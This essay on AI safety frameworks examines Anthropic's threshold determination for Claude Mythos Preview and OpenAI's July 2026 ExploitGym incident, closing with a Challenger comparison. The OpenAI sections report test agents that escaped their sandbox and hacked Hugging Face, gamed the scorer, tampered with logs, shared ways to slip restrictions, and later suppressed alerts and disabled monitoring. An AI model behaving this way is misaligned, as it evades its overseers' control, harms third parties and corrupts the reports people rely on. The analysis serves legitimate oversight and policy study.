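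Two of OpenAI's newer models later reportedly worked alone for days during the Hugging Face attack. Johnston told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The attack made it harder for OpenAI to use the condition it had added, long-range autonomy, to explain why the newer models lacked the safeguards, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

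## Claude Mythos Preview and the difficulty of proving a crossed threshold

To prove a substantive breach, a critic usually has to show that a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI's critics didn't have to show this for GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had treated the model as High. When a developer decides that its model is below the threshold, a critic who disagrees has to prove the developer wrong.

In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It found that its models had started to improve faster than before, but attributed this to its human researchers rather than to AI. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

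Critics have accused Anthropic of publishing its analysis of Mythos Preview late, but not of a substantive breach over this decision. Crossing the threshold would not have been a substantive breach by itself, because since Version 3.0 the RSP has only recommended the matching security measures. But even under a framework that required safeguards at that point, a critic would face the same problems in proving that the model had crossed the threshold.

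### What counts as crossing

Under version 3.1 of the RSP, which applied in April, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if it can dramatically speed up AI progress by automating research, for example by doubling the pace.

Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop. It therefore counts only acceleration that comes from AI. If the company doubled its pace by hiring people or buying chips, no model would have crossed the threshold. Using AI to make each researcher twice as productive would not be enough either, because extra effort brings diminishing returns and researchers still need computing power to test their ideas.

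To apply this rule, Anthropic has to compare its actual pace with the pace it would have had without the model. Nobody can observe the second pace, so every determination depends on an estimate of it.

### The evidence in the system card

Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks that its models failed, because a model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to speed up research. Mythos Preview met the standards for four and eight hours of skilled human work on every task, and the 40-hour standard on two of the three tasks that had one. For example, it made one piece of code run 399 times faster, and a 300-fold gain counts as 40 hours of work. Anthropic concluded that the tasks could no longer show that a model fell short, and it did not use them in its determination.

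Anthropic relied mainly on its own experience with the model. Its staff had used the model since February, and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged from talking to them and observing their work that it was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic gave examples of the model's mistakes. In a tutorial on chip programming, a user caught four factual errors, some after asking the model to check its facts. In another example, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a favorable measurement by chance. These examples are evidence of odd weaknesses, but they do not measure how much the model speeds up research when it works well.

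Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it did not do so this time.

The trend in overall capability was the most worrying evidence. Anthropic adapted an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single score for each model. It then divided the rate of improvement after a recent model by the rate before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model was the breakpoint.

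Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains the spread. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6. With the later breakpoint, the new rate depends on little besides Mythos Preview, so one unusually good model could look like a lasting change. The model's score is also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it.

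### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

Anthropic argued that the faster progress did not mean AI had doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped much. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public because the details were sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers some more information.

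It also pointed out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the trend could not show that Mythos Preview itself had crossed the threshold. This is correct but not very reassuring, because the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview would contribute to the next models, and Anthropic had not yet been able to observe that.

Another argument was that the model did not raise productivity enough to double overall progress. Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic calculated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

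The calculation depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and Anthropic did not publish its estimate of this. In a simple model, progress grows as researchers' output raised to a fixed power. If the power is 0.5, a fourfold gain in output doubles progress, which puts Mythos Preview at the threshold. If doubling progress takes a fortyfold gain, as Anthropic's statement suggests, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress only 1.3 times. Anthropic has not shown why readers should prefer the lower power, but outsiders cannot prove that the higher one is correct.

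Anthropic wrote that when it checked early claims that Claude Mythos Preview had made major discoveries, the model's contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had only reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic acknowledged that its checks were biased, since it mainly examined claims that the model had done something impressive and would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

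Together, these arguments make Anthropic's conclusion more likely than not. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also thought that AI was probably not making researchers productive enough to explain the jump. But the most important argument relies on private interviews, and the productivity argument relies on an unpublished number.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thought Anthropic was probably right but found the evidence weaker than the company did. He considered the loss of confidence an important change in itself, because a mistake about this threshold could be catastrophic. Anthropic had written that it would need to investigate further if it detected faster progress, and Mowshowitz replied that it had now detected such progress.

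Mowshowitz's best objection concerns the survey. Anthropic called the results consistent with the model being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. Mowshowitz answered that this was the wrong question, because the same results could also be consistent with a model over or very near the threshold. To rule that out, Anthropic would need results that such a model would be unlikely to produce. He thought Anthropic had such evidence for Claude Opus 4.6, but that the evidence for Mythos Preview was inconclusive.

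He also complained that Anthropic compared the model with senior researchers when the test was about junior ones. This is less convincing, because to cross the threshold by that route, a model has to replace the whole research staff, including senior people. The survey's focus on entry-level work is the odder choice. A clear "no" would have been useful, since a model that cannot replace a junior researcher cannot replace everyone, but it would not have shown whether the model could double the pace of progress while people stayed in their jobs.

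More broadly, Mowshowitz argues that readers have to trust Anthropic. He had already written in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that trust was the policy's central principle, because the company can change the text at any time and relies on making a strong argument rather than meeting fixed conditions.

### The determinations for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic assessed in February 2026, had also done too well on most of the older tests for them to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members and reported that none believed the model met the threshold. The nonprofit METR, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found several problems with the survey.

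Five of the 16 at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, but did not contact the people whose answers were reassuring. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The lowest available answer was a chance below 50 per cent that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. The questionnaire also asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

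METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence. METR had done its own testing of the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, so outsiders had much less experience with it to draw on.

The margin had narrowed by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the following month, in the Opus 5.5 system card, the company estimated the speed-up was at least 1.5 times. Because that estimate is only a lower bound, it does not show that the speed-up was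 less than twofold.

Anthropic also began to measure how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. That is a large change, but the pace of progress cannot be calculated from it, because the share can grow without research going much faster if the model takes over tasks that were never holding research up.

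The determinations are also hard to compare because Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to the RSP since February.

### Obstacles to proof

Words such as "dramatic" make a threshold hard to apply. Anthropic mentions doubling only as an example, so a critic could argue that 1.8 times is dramatic enough, and Anthropic could answer that even a brief doubling is not. The dispute over a biological and chemical weapons threshold was more awkward. A model crosses that threshold if it can "significantly help" certain attackers make new kinds of weapons. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did so because they make people generally more productive. It said it had meant something like constant access to a world-leading expert, and that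 it would probably revise the wording. An outsider who proved that the model met the published definition would therefore not have convinced Anthropic that it had crossed the threshold.

Tests create a different problem, because a model that fails a task may only have needed better instructions or more time. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers had severely limited its time, so the result is a lower bound on its ability. But success on such a task does not prove that a model has crossed the threshold, because the problem had quick feedback and easily checked answers, which much real research lacks. OpenAI's proxy tests for autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex had a similar weakness.

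Anthropic also holds most of the evidence. Only it could interview its researchers about how they had made their advances or watch the model at work inside the company for weeks. It has commercial and safety reasons to keep some of this private. The safety concern is that publishing methods for faster progress would help other developers build dangerous models sooner. These reasons for privacy are strongest for the facts that matter most to this threshold.

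Even if an outsider had all the evidence, the policy would still leave the final determination to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. A critic who reaches a different conclusion has shown that the officer may be mistaken, but not that Anthropic breached its policy. Version 2.2 made a breach easier to argue because it put the burden of proof on the company. Under that version, critics could have quoted Anthropic's own doubts about Mythos Preview and argued that Anthropic had not met that burden.

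### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance, before testing, of being over a threshold. A test flags 80 per cent of models over the threshold and clears 90 per cent of those under it.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are over the threshold. The test flags 160 of them and misses 40. Of the 800 models under the threshold, it clears 720 and wrongly flags 80. So 760 models pass, and 40 of those (about 5 per cent) are over the threshold. Of the 240 models the test flags, 160 (about 67 per cent) are over it.

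A pass therefore makes it much less likely that the model is over the threshold, but doesn't rule it out. A flag makes it likely that the model is over the threshold, but one flag in three is wrong. These probabilities also depend on how likely people thought it was before the test that the model was over the threshold.

| Chance of being over before the test | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
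| 5 per cent | 1 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 5 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 18 per cent | 89 per cent |

A developer and a critic can both update correctly on the same flag and still disagree about whether a model is over the threshold. A developer who initially put the probability at 5 per cent can reasonably believe that the model is probably under, while a critic who started at 50 per cent can be almost sure that it is over.

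When testing is weak, a pass is weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold. If poor prompting means that the test catches only 40 per cent of the models over the threshold, a pass lowers the chance that a model is over it from the original 20 per cent to 14 per cent, instead of to 5 per cent. A test that every new model triggers leaves the chance at 20 per cent. Anthropic's research tasks had nearly reached that point with Mythos Preview.

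Real cases are harder than this one because nobody knows the error rates. To measure how often a test catches models over the threshold, testers need models they already know are over it. In April 2026, they had no such models for the automated research threshold.

### What an outsider could prove

An outsider could prove from the system card alone that Anthropic detected faster progress, that its older tests had stopped being useful and that its conclusion relied heavily on one officer's judgement. If Anthropic had published no determination, an outsider could have proved a procedural breach. Neither these facts nor a missing determination would prove that the model was over the threshold.

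In the worked example, a flag might be enough for a civil court, which decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. But the critic would first have to defend the 20 per cent starting point and the test's error rates, and the developer's experts would dispute both.

Dishonesty by a developer would be easier to prove than a sincere mistake. If internal messages showed that the officer believed Mythos Preview had doubled the pace of research, or that the interviewed researchers had in fact relied heavily on AI, a critic would not need to measure the model, and California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply. A sincere mistake would leave no evidence of this kind. There is no sign of such messages, and Anthropic volunteered many of the doubts that its critics now quote.

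### Outside reviews

A reviewer with access to private evidence can correct some errors. METR learned about the missing answer because it saw the survey questions for Opus 4.6 and a summary of the follow-up conversations. It expected Anthropic to correct the report as a result. Anthropic's yearly audit covers only procedure, so it probably would not have found this error.

But Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review. It had the same power over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a review of the August Risk Report based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic did not block or redact either review, but readers who see only published reviews cannot know whether a company would have allowed a harsher one.

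On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access much like that of its own employees. It said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, but Anthropic can still remove some material, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models work.

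METR is allowed to say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it considers the removal justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

These terms directly address the problem of private evidence. METR's staff could ask researchers how they made an advance and compare their answers with the records. They could also watch a determination being made, instead of reading the finished argument for it.

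However, six people can examine only part of what a large company does, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replied that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

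Redactions are a more serious limit. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories reported in October. The investigation had been under way for months, so it may have started under older terms. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They still have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence shows, although METR has less reason than Anthropic to prefer a reassuring answer.

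METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. But if "most of the increase" meant 60 per cent, AI would have raised the pace to only about 1.6 times the old rate. The estimate also describes October, so it does not show whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold six months earlier.

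METR was more cautious in a formal review published on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had crossed the early warning threshold. METR did not reach a firmer conclusion even though it had seen a private version of the Risk Report and a great deal of other unpublished data. Better access cannot settle what counts as dramatic, because Anthropic would first have to specify which period it compares with, how it separates AI's contribution from everything else, and what number counts as crossing the threshold.

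## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to carry out a task. The damage was visible and OpenAI admitted that its agents had caused it, whereas critics in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Mythos Preview had to argue about what a model might be able to do.

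It is much less clear whether OpenAI breached its safety framework. The Preparedness Framework ties several of its safeguards to deployment, but these agents were still being tested. California sued OpenAI in November under general laws on unfair business practices and public dangers, which do not depend on capability thresholds.

### From the test to Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It relied instead on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet.

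The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, and a research model of similar size, which did most of the attacking. OpenAI had trained the research model to work for long periods and to cooperate with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests. Agents had improvised a message board inside a shared software service, and those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones they discussed there. Agents also found a previously unknown flaw in the service and used it to reach the internet, where they searched for material about their tasks and came across exposed login details of Hugging Face users.

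| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairing an earlier break-in by its agents |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face and begins containing it |
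| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one such process to administrator-level access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents reasoned and worked together. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack itself, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

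The researchers found that within four hours the agents had worked out a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. The agents then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI likewise describes the break-in at Hugging Face as a by-product of the agents' attempts to do well on the test. As far as anyone has found, the agents had no wider plan to harm the company.

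KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

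### Earlier signs

The agents had been probing the same shared service since the spring. In May, one agent tried to get around the block on internet access when it could not open the files it needed. Another left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By May 26 agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity.

On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and the improvised message board, but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later, heavy use by the agents took the service offline, and responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the access the agents had used and resumed the tests on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance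 of the message board.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Warnings accumulated similarly in the years before the Challenger disaster.

The outside review does little to verify what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, so the public account of those months comes mainly from OpenAI. The company asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but leaves out the earlier warnings and the activity on July 19 that finally led to an investigation.

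### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped ExploitGym and cut the research environment's external connections. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models, though it found and stopped one more version on July 29. On July 25 it halted training and use of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it.

The longer-term changes include stronger isolation for risky code and several independent barriers between the agents and the internet. OpenAI also extended a monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning and actions, to cover training and evaluation. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On June 27, by contrast, staff confirmed the unexpected activity but let the run continue.

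OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It says its earlier monitoring focused more on staff's use of models for coding than on research work. OpenAI was therefore monitoring ordinary work more closely than this test, in which it had deliberately removed the models' usual safeguards and asked them to hack.

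### Duties in testing and at release

In its technical report, OpenAI mentions the Preparedness Framework when describing the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees it, but does not say whether the incident breached the framework. That depends on when the framework requires safeguards. It requires them for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well, whatever OpenAI plans to do with the model.

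| Safeguards | When the framework requires them | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Against misuse, at High in cybersecurity | External deployment | No duty in an internal test |
| Against misalignment, at High in cybersecurity | Large-scale internal deployment | Unclear whether a test counts |
| Security controls, at High in cybersecurity | The clause mentions no release | A breach is possible but hard to show |
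| During development, at Critical | Before any deployment | A duty only if a model was Critical |

OpenAI did not breach the misuse requirement by switching off its filters, because that requirement concerns outside users. A developer also cannot measure how well a model hacks while a filter blocks its attempts. But a developer that removes one protection for a test needs to be more confident in the others, and the framework's misuse clause does not cover this.

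The misalignment requirement is harder to apply. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI argued that the model could not work alone for long. That defence would be weak after an attack that lasted days. A stronger argument would be that an evaluation is not a deployment. Deploying a model usually means putting it to work, and developers test it beforehand to learn what precautions that work will need.

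A critic could answer that running about 1,200 agents with access to software tools is large-scale by any ordinary standard, and that a model can escape its controls as easily during a test as on a job. This reading fits the purpose of the clause better, although OpenAI's is closer to the meaning of "deployment". The framework does not define "large-scale", so the text alone cannot settle the disagreement.

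The security clause may give critics their best argument, because it contains no condition about release. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. If the clause required controls to protect that infrastructure from the company's own models, those controls failed. OpenAI could reply that such controls are mainly meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, and its technical report describes no such theft. Outsiders would need to know which controls OpenAI had adopted to meet the clause before calling their failure a breach.

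SB 53 also has a gap, because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident, which developers must report, only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported any injury from this attack. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to draw out that behaviour. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might qualify, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, for which the Act sets a very high threshold.

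So the attack may not have breached any clause. It began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release, where the framework's rules were weakest. By contrast, critics who alleged a breach over GPT-5.3-Codex could point to a clause that OpenAI had probably broken, but not to any harm. The harm to Hugging Face did not depend on what OpenAI had promised, and any breach of the misalignment clause would have counted even if Hugging Face had kept the agents out.

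### Were the models already Critical?

OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity when it released the model. Its technical report gives no rating for the research model, although Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI had earlier described that model as "even more capable". If neither model was Critical, the duty to have safeguards during development did not apply.

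GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in September does not show that OpenAI had underrated the July models, because Astra is a different model. But OpenAI was already using another internal model from Astra's family in July. It reports that on July 19, agents using that model picked up material left over from the earlier attack and regained administrator access to the shared service.

OpenAI stresses that the July model and Astra had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. This is reasonable evidence that the two models tend to act differently, but weaker evidence of what the July model was able to do, and the Critical threshold concerns ability. OpenAI would need to publish test results for the July model to show that it was clearly less capable than Astra.

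The attack also came close to the Critical threshold, which concerns breaking into many hardened critical systems without human help. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

This falls short of proof, because hundreds of agents worked together and used login details that other people had already exposed. They broke into one company's systems and made limited use of a few other services, which does not show that they could defeat many critical systems. A High rating may still have been too low for the research model, if OpenAI had given it that rating at all.

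OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how capable its models were, but a duty that starts only after a Critical determination gives no protection during the test that leads to it. OpenAI could avoid this problem by containing an untested model as though it were Critical until the results showed otherwise.

### The states' letter

On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman about the attack. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, signed first. The attorneys general of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania also signed, but California's did not. The letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on press reports because OpenAI had not yet published its technical account. The attorneys general cited notes in which an agent explained how others could free themselves from OpenAI's restrictions, earlier tests in which monitoring systems had become disconnected, and staff who struggled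 to keep up with the volume of data.

They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy laws, but cited no safety framework. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of records, including any complaints about the safety of its tests, and demanded that it protect whistleblowers. Such complaints could show whether staff had asked for stronger precautions before July.

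The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. A pause makes sense after a failure of this size, but a long one would leave OpenAI unable to tell whether a new model was High or Critical, and the framework depends on knowing this. Better containment would protect the public while still letting OpenAI find out.

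### California's case

California filed its lawsuit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's rules on public nuisance. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

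The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring that it did not provide, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Its examples beyond Hugging Face include OpenAI's models allegedly accessing non-public data from Australian government websites in June, as IBTimes UK reports.

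A public nuisance is a harm or danger that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this risk outweighs the tests' social value. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and that their test environment was flawed. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

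OpenAI's technical report supports much of that allegation's factual account, including the alert on June 27 and the decision to let the run continue. Foreseeability is more open to dispute. Staff knew by early July that agents could take over the shared service, but OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and the agents then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw. The state would have to persuade a court that OpenAI should have expected the agents to find another way out. That seems a reasonable expectation given what they had already done in June.

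California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a line that CBS News and other outlets repeated. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and the state has not confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. There is no published list of the incidents or definition of losing control, so the figure could include many minor escapes alongside the serious ones.

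The state does not cite SB 53 on the complaint's first page. In the introduction, it accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but that passage does not name the Preparedness Framework or any other policy. If OpenAI told the public that it would keep dangerous models under certain controls and did not do so, the state could still use the framework as evidence that OpenAI misled customers, even if OpenAI had a technical defence to each clause. The law's ban on unlawful practices might also let the state rely on a breach of SB 53, though it would have to prove that breach.

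California also cites later evidence about models in ordinary internal use. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This disclosure may be more relevant to the misalignment clause than the Hugging Face attack is, because OpenAI could not argue that those agents were only taking a test.

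OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and developed a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions, and that it would continue to work with the Attorney General. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

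The reply about other developers has some merit as a complaint about fairness, and it may help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knew how to contain such agents. But it does not explain why staff let the June run continue after an alert. The steps OpenAI took after July are a better argument against a sweeping court order than against liability for what had already happened.

### What a state can plead after harm

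The Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex cited a disputed clause and a disputed ability, but it had no victim to cite. By November, hundreds of agents had escaped, so the state did not have to estimate the chance that one might. It could also compare OpenAI's assurances about secure testing with OpenAI's own account of the failure. The state did not need to prove that any model was High or Critical, because the important questions for a nuisance claim are how much danger the testing created and for whom. A court can examine those questions without interpreting the Preparedness Framework.

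California still has to connect the attack on Hugging Face to a wider public danger. OpenAI can argue that the attack was a private wrong, that OpenAI has since repaired its test environment, and that the other reported incidents were mostly minor. This is probably why the count of more than 80 incidents matters so much to the state's case. The incidents would help California show a continuing danger if many of them involved outside systems, but they would support OpenAI if they were harmless sandbox errors.

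A state can also ask for remedies that a watchdog has no power to impose. California is asking a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away profits from any unlawful conduct. Engadget reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named companies, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the other remedies could matter far more to OpenAI. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled, could produce a much larger sum.

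LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five AI companies on November 12 to halt further development. Because the coalition is asking a court to act on largely future dangers, it will probably face more of the difficulties that the Midas Project faced in February. California can rely on an attack that has already happened, but only because OpenAI's safeguards failed to prevent it.

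## The Challenger disaster and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. NASA had found damage to such seals on many earlier flights and each time decided the shuttle could keep flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing bad has followed.

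OpenAI's decision to keep running its hacking tests after its agents had misbehaved looks similar. But the AI cases fit only parts of Vaughan's model, which describes something more specific than ignoring warnings.

### The seal and its standard

Morton Thiokol built each booster as a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a main ring and a backup, sealed each joint between segments. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage to them.

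Doubts about the design began years before the first flight. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its firing pressure. The joint opened under the pressure, though engineers had predicted it would close, and this could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. Thiokol did not think the movement would cause serious problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recommended a redesign. In 1979 Ray drafted, and his branch chief signed, a memo that called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". NASA kept the design.

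NASA also had a written rule that every subsystem, with a few exceptions such as the main structure, had to be able to suffer a failure without preventing a safe end to the mission. In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once pressure had built up, so the joint no longer met the rule. NASA officials waived the rule for the joint in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. But managers kept treating the backup ring as reliable and later cited it as a reason to accept damage to the main ring.

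### The damage, flight by flight

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | They accepted the risk, because they calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
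| January 1985, at 53°F, the coldest launch until then | Gas had passed the main ring in several joints and heated a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main ring at the rocket's nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

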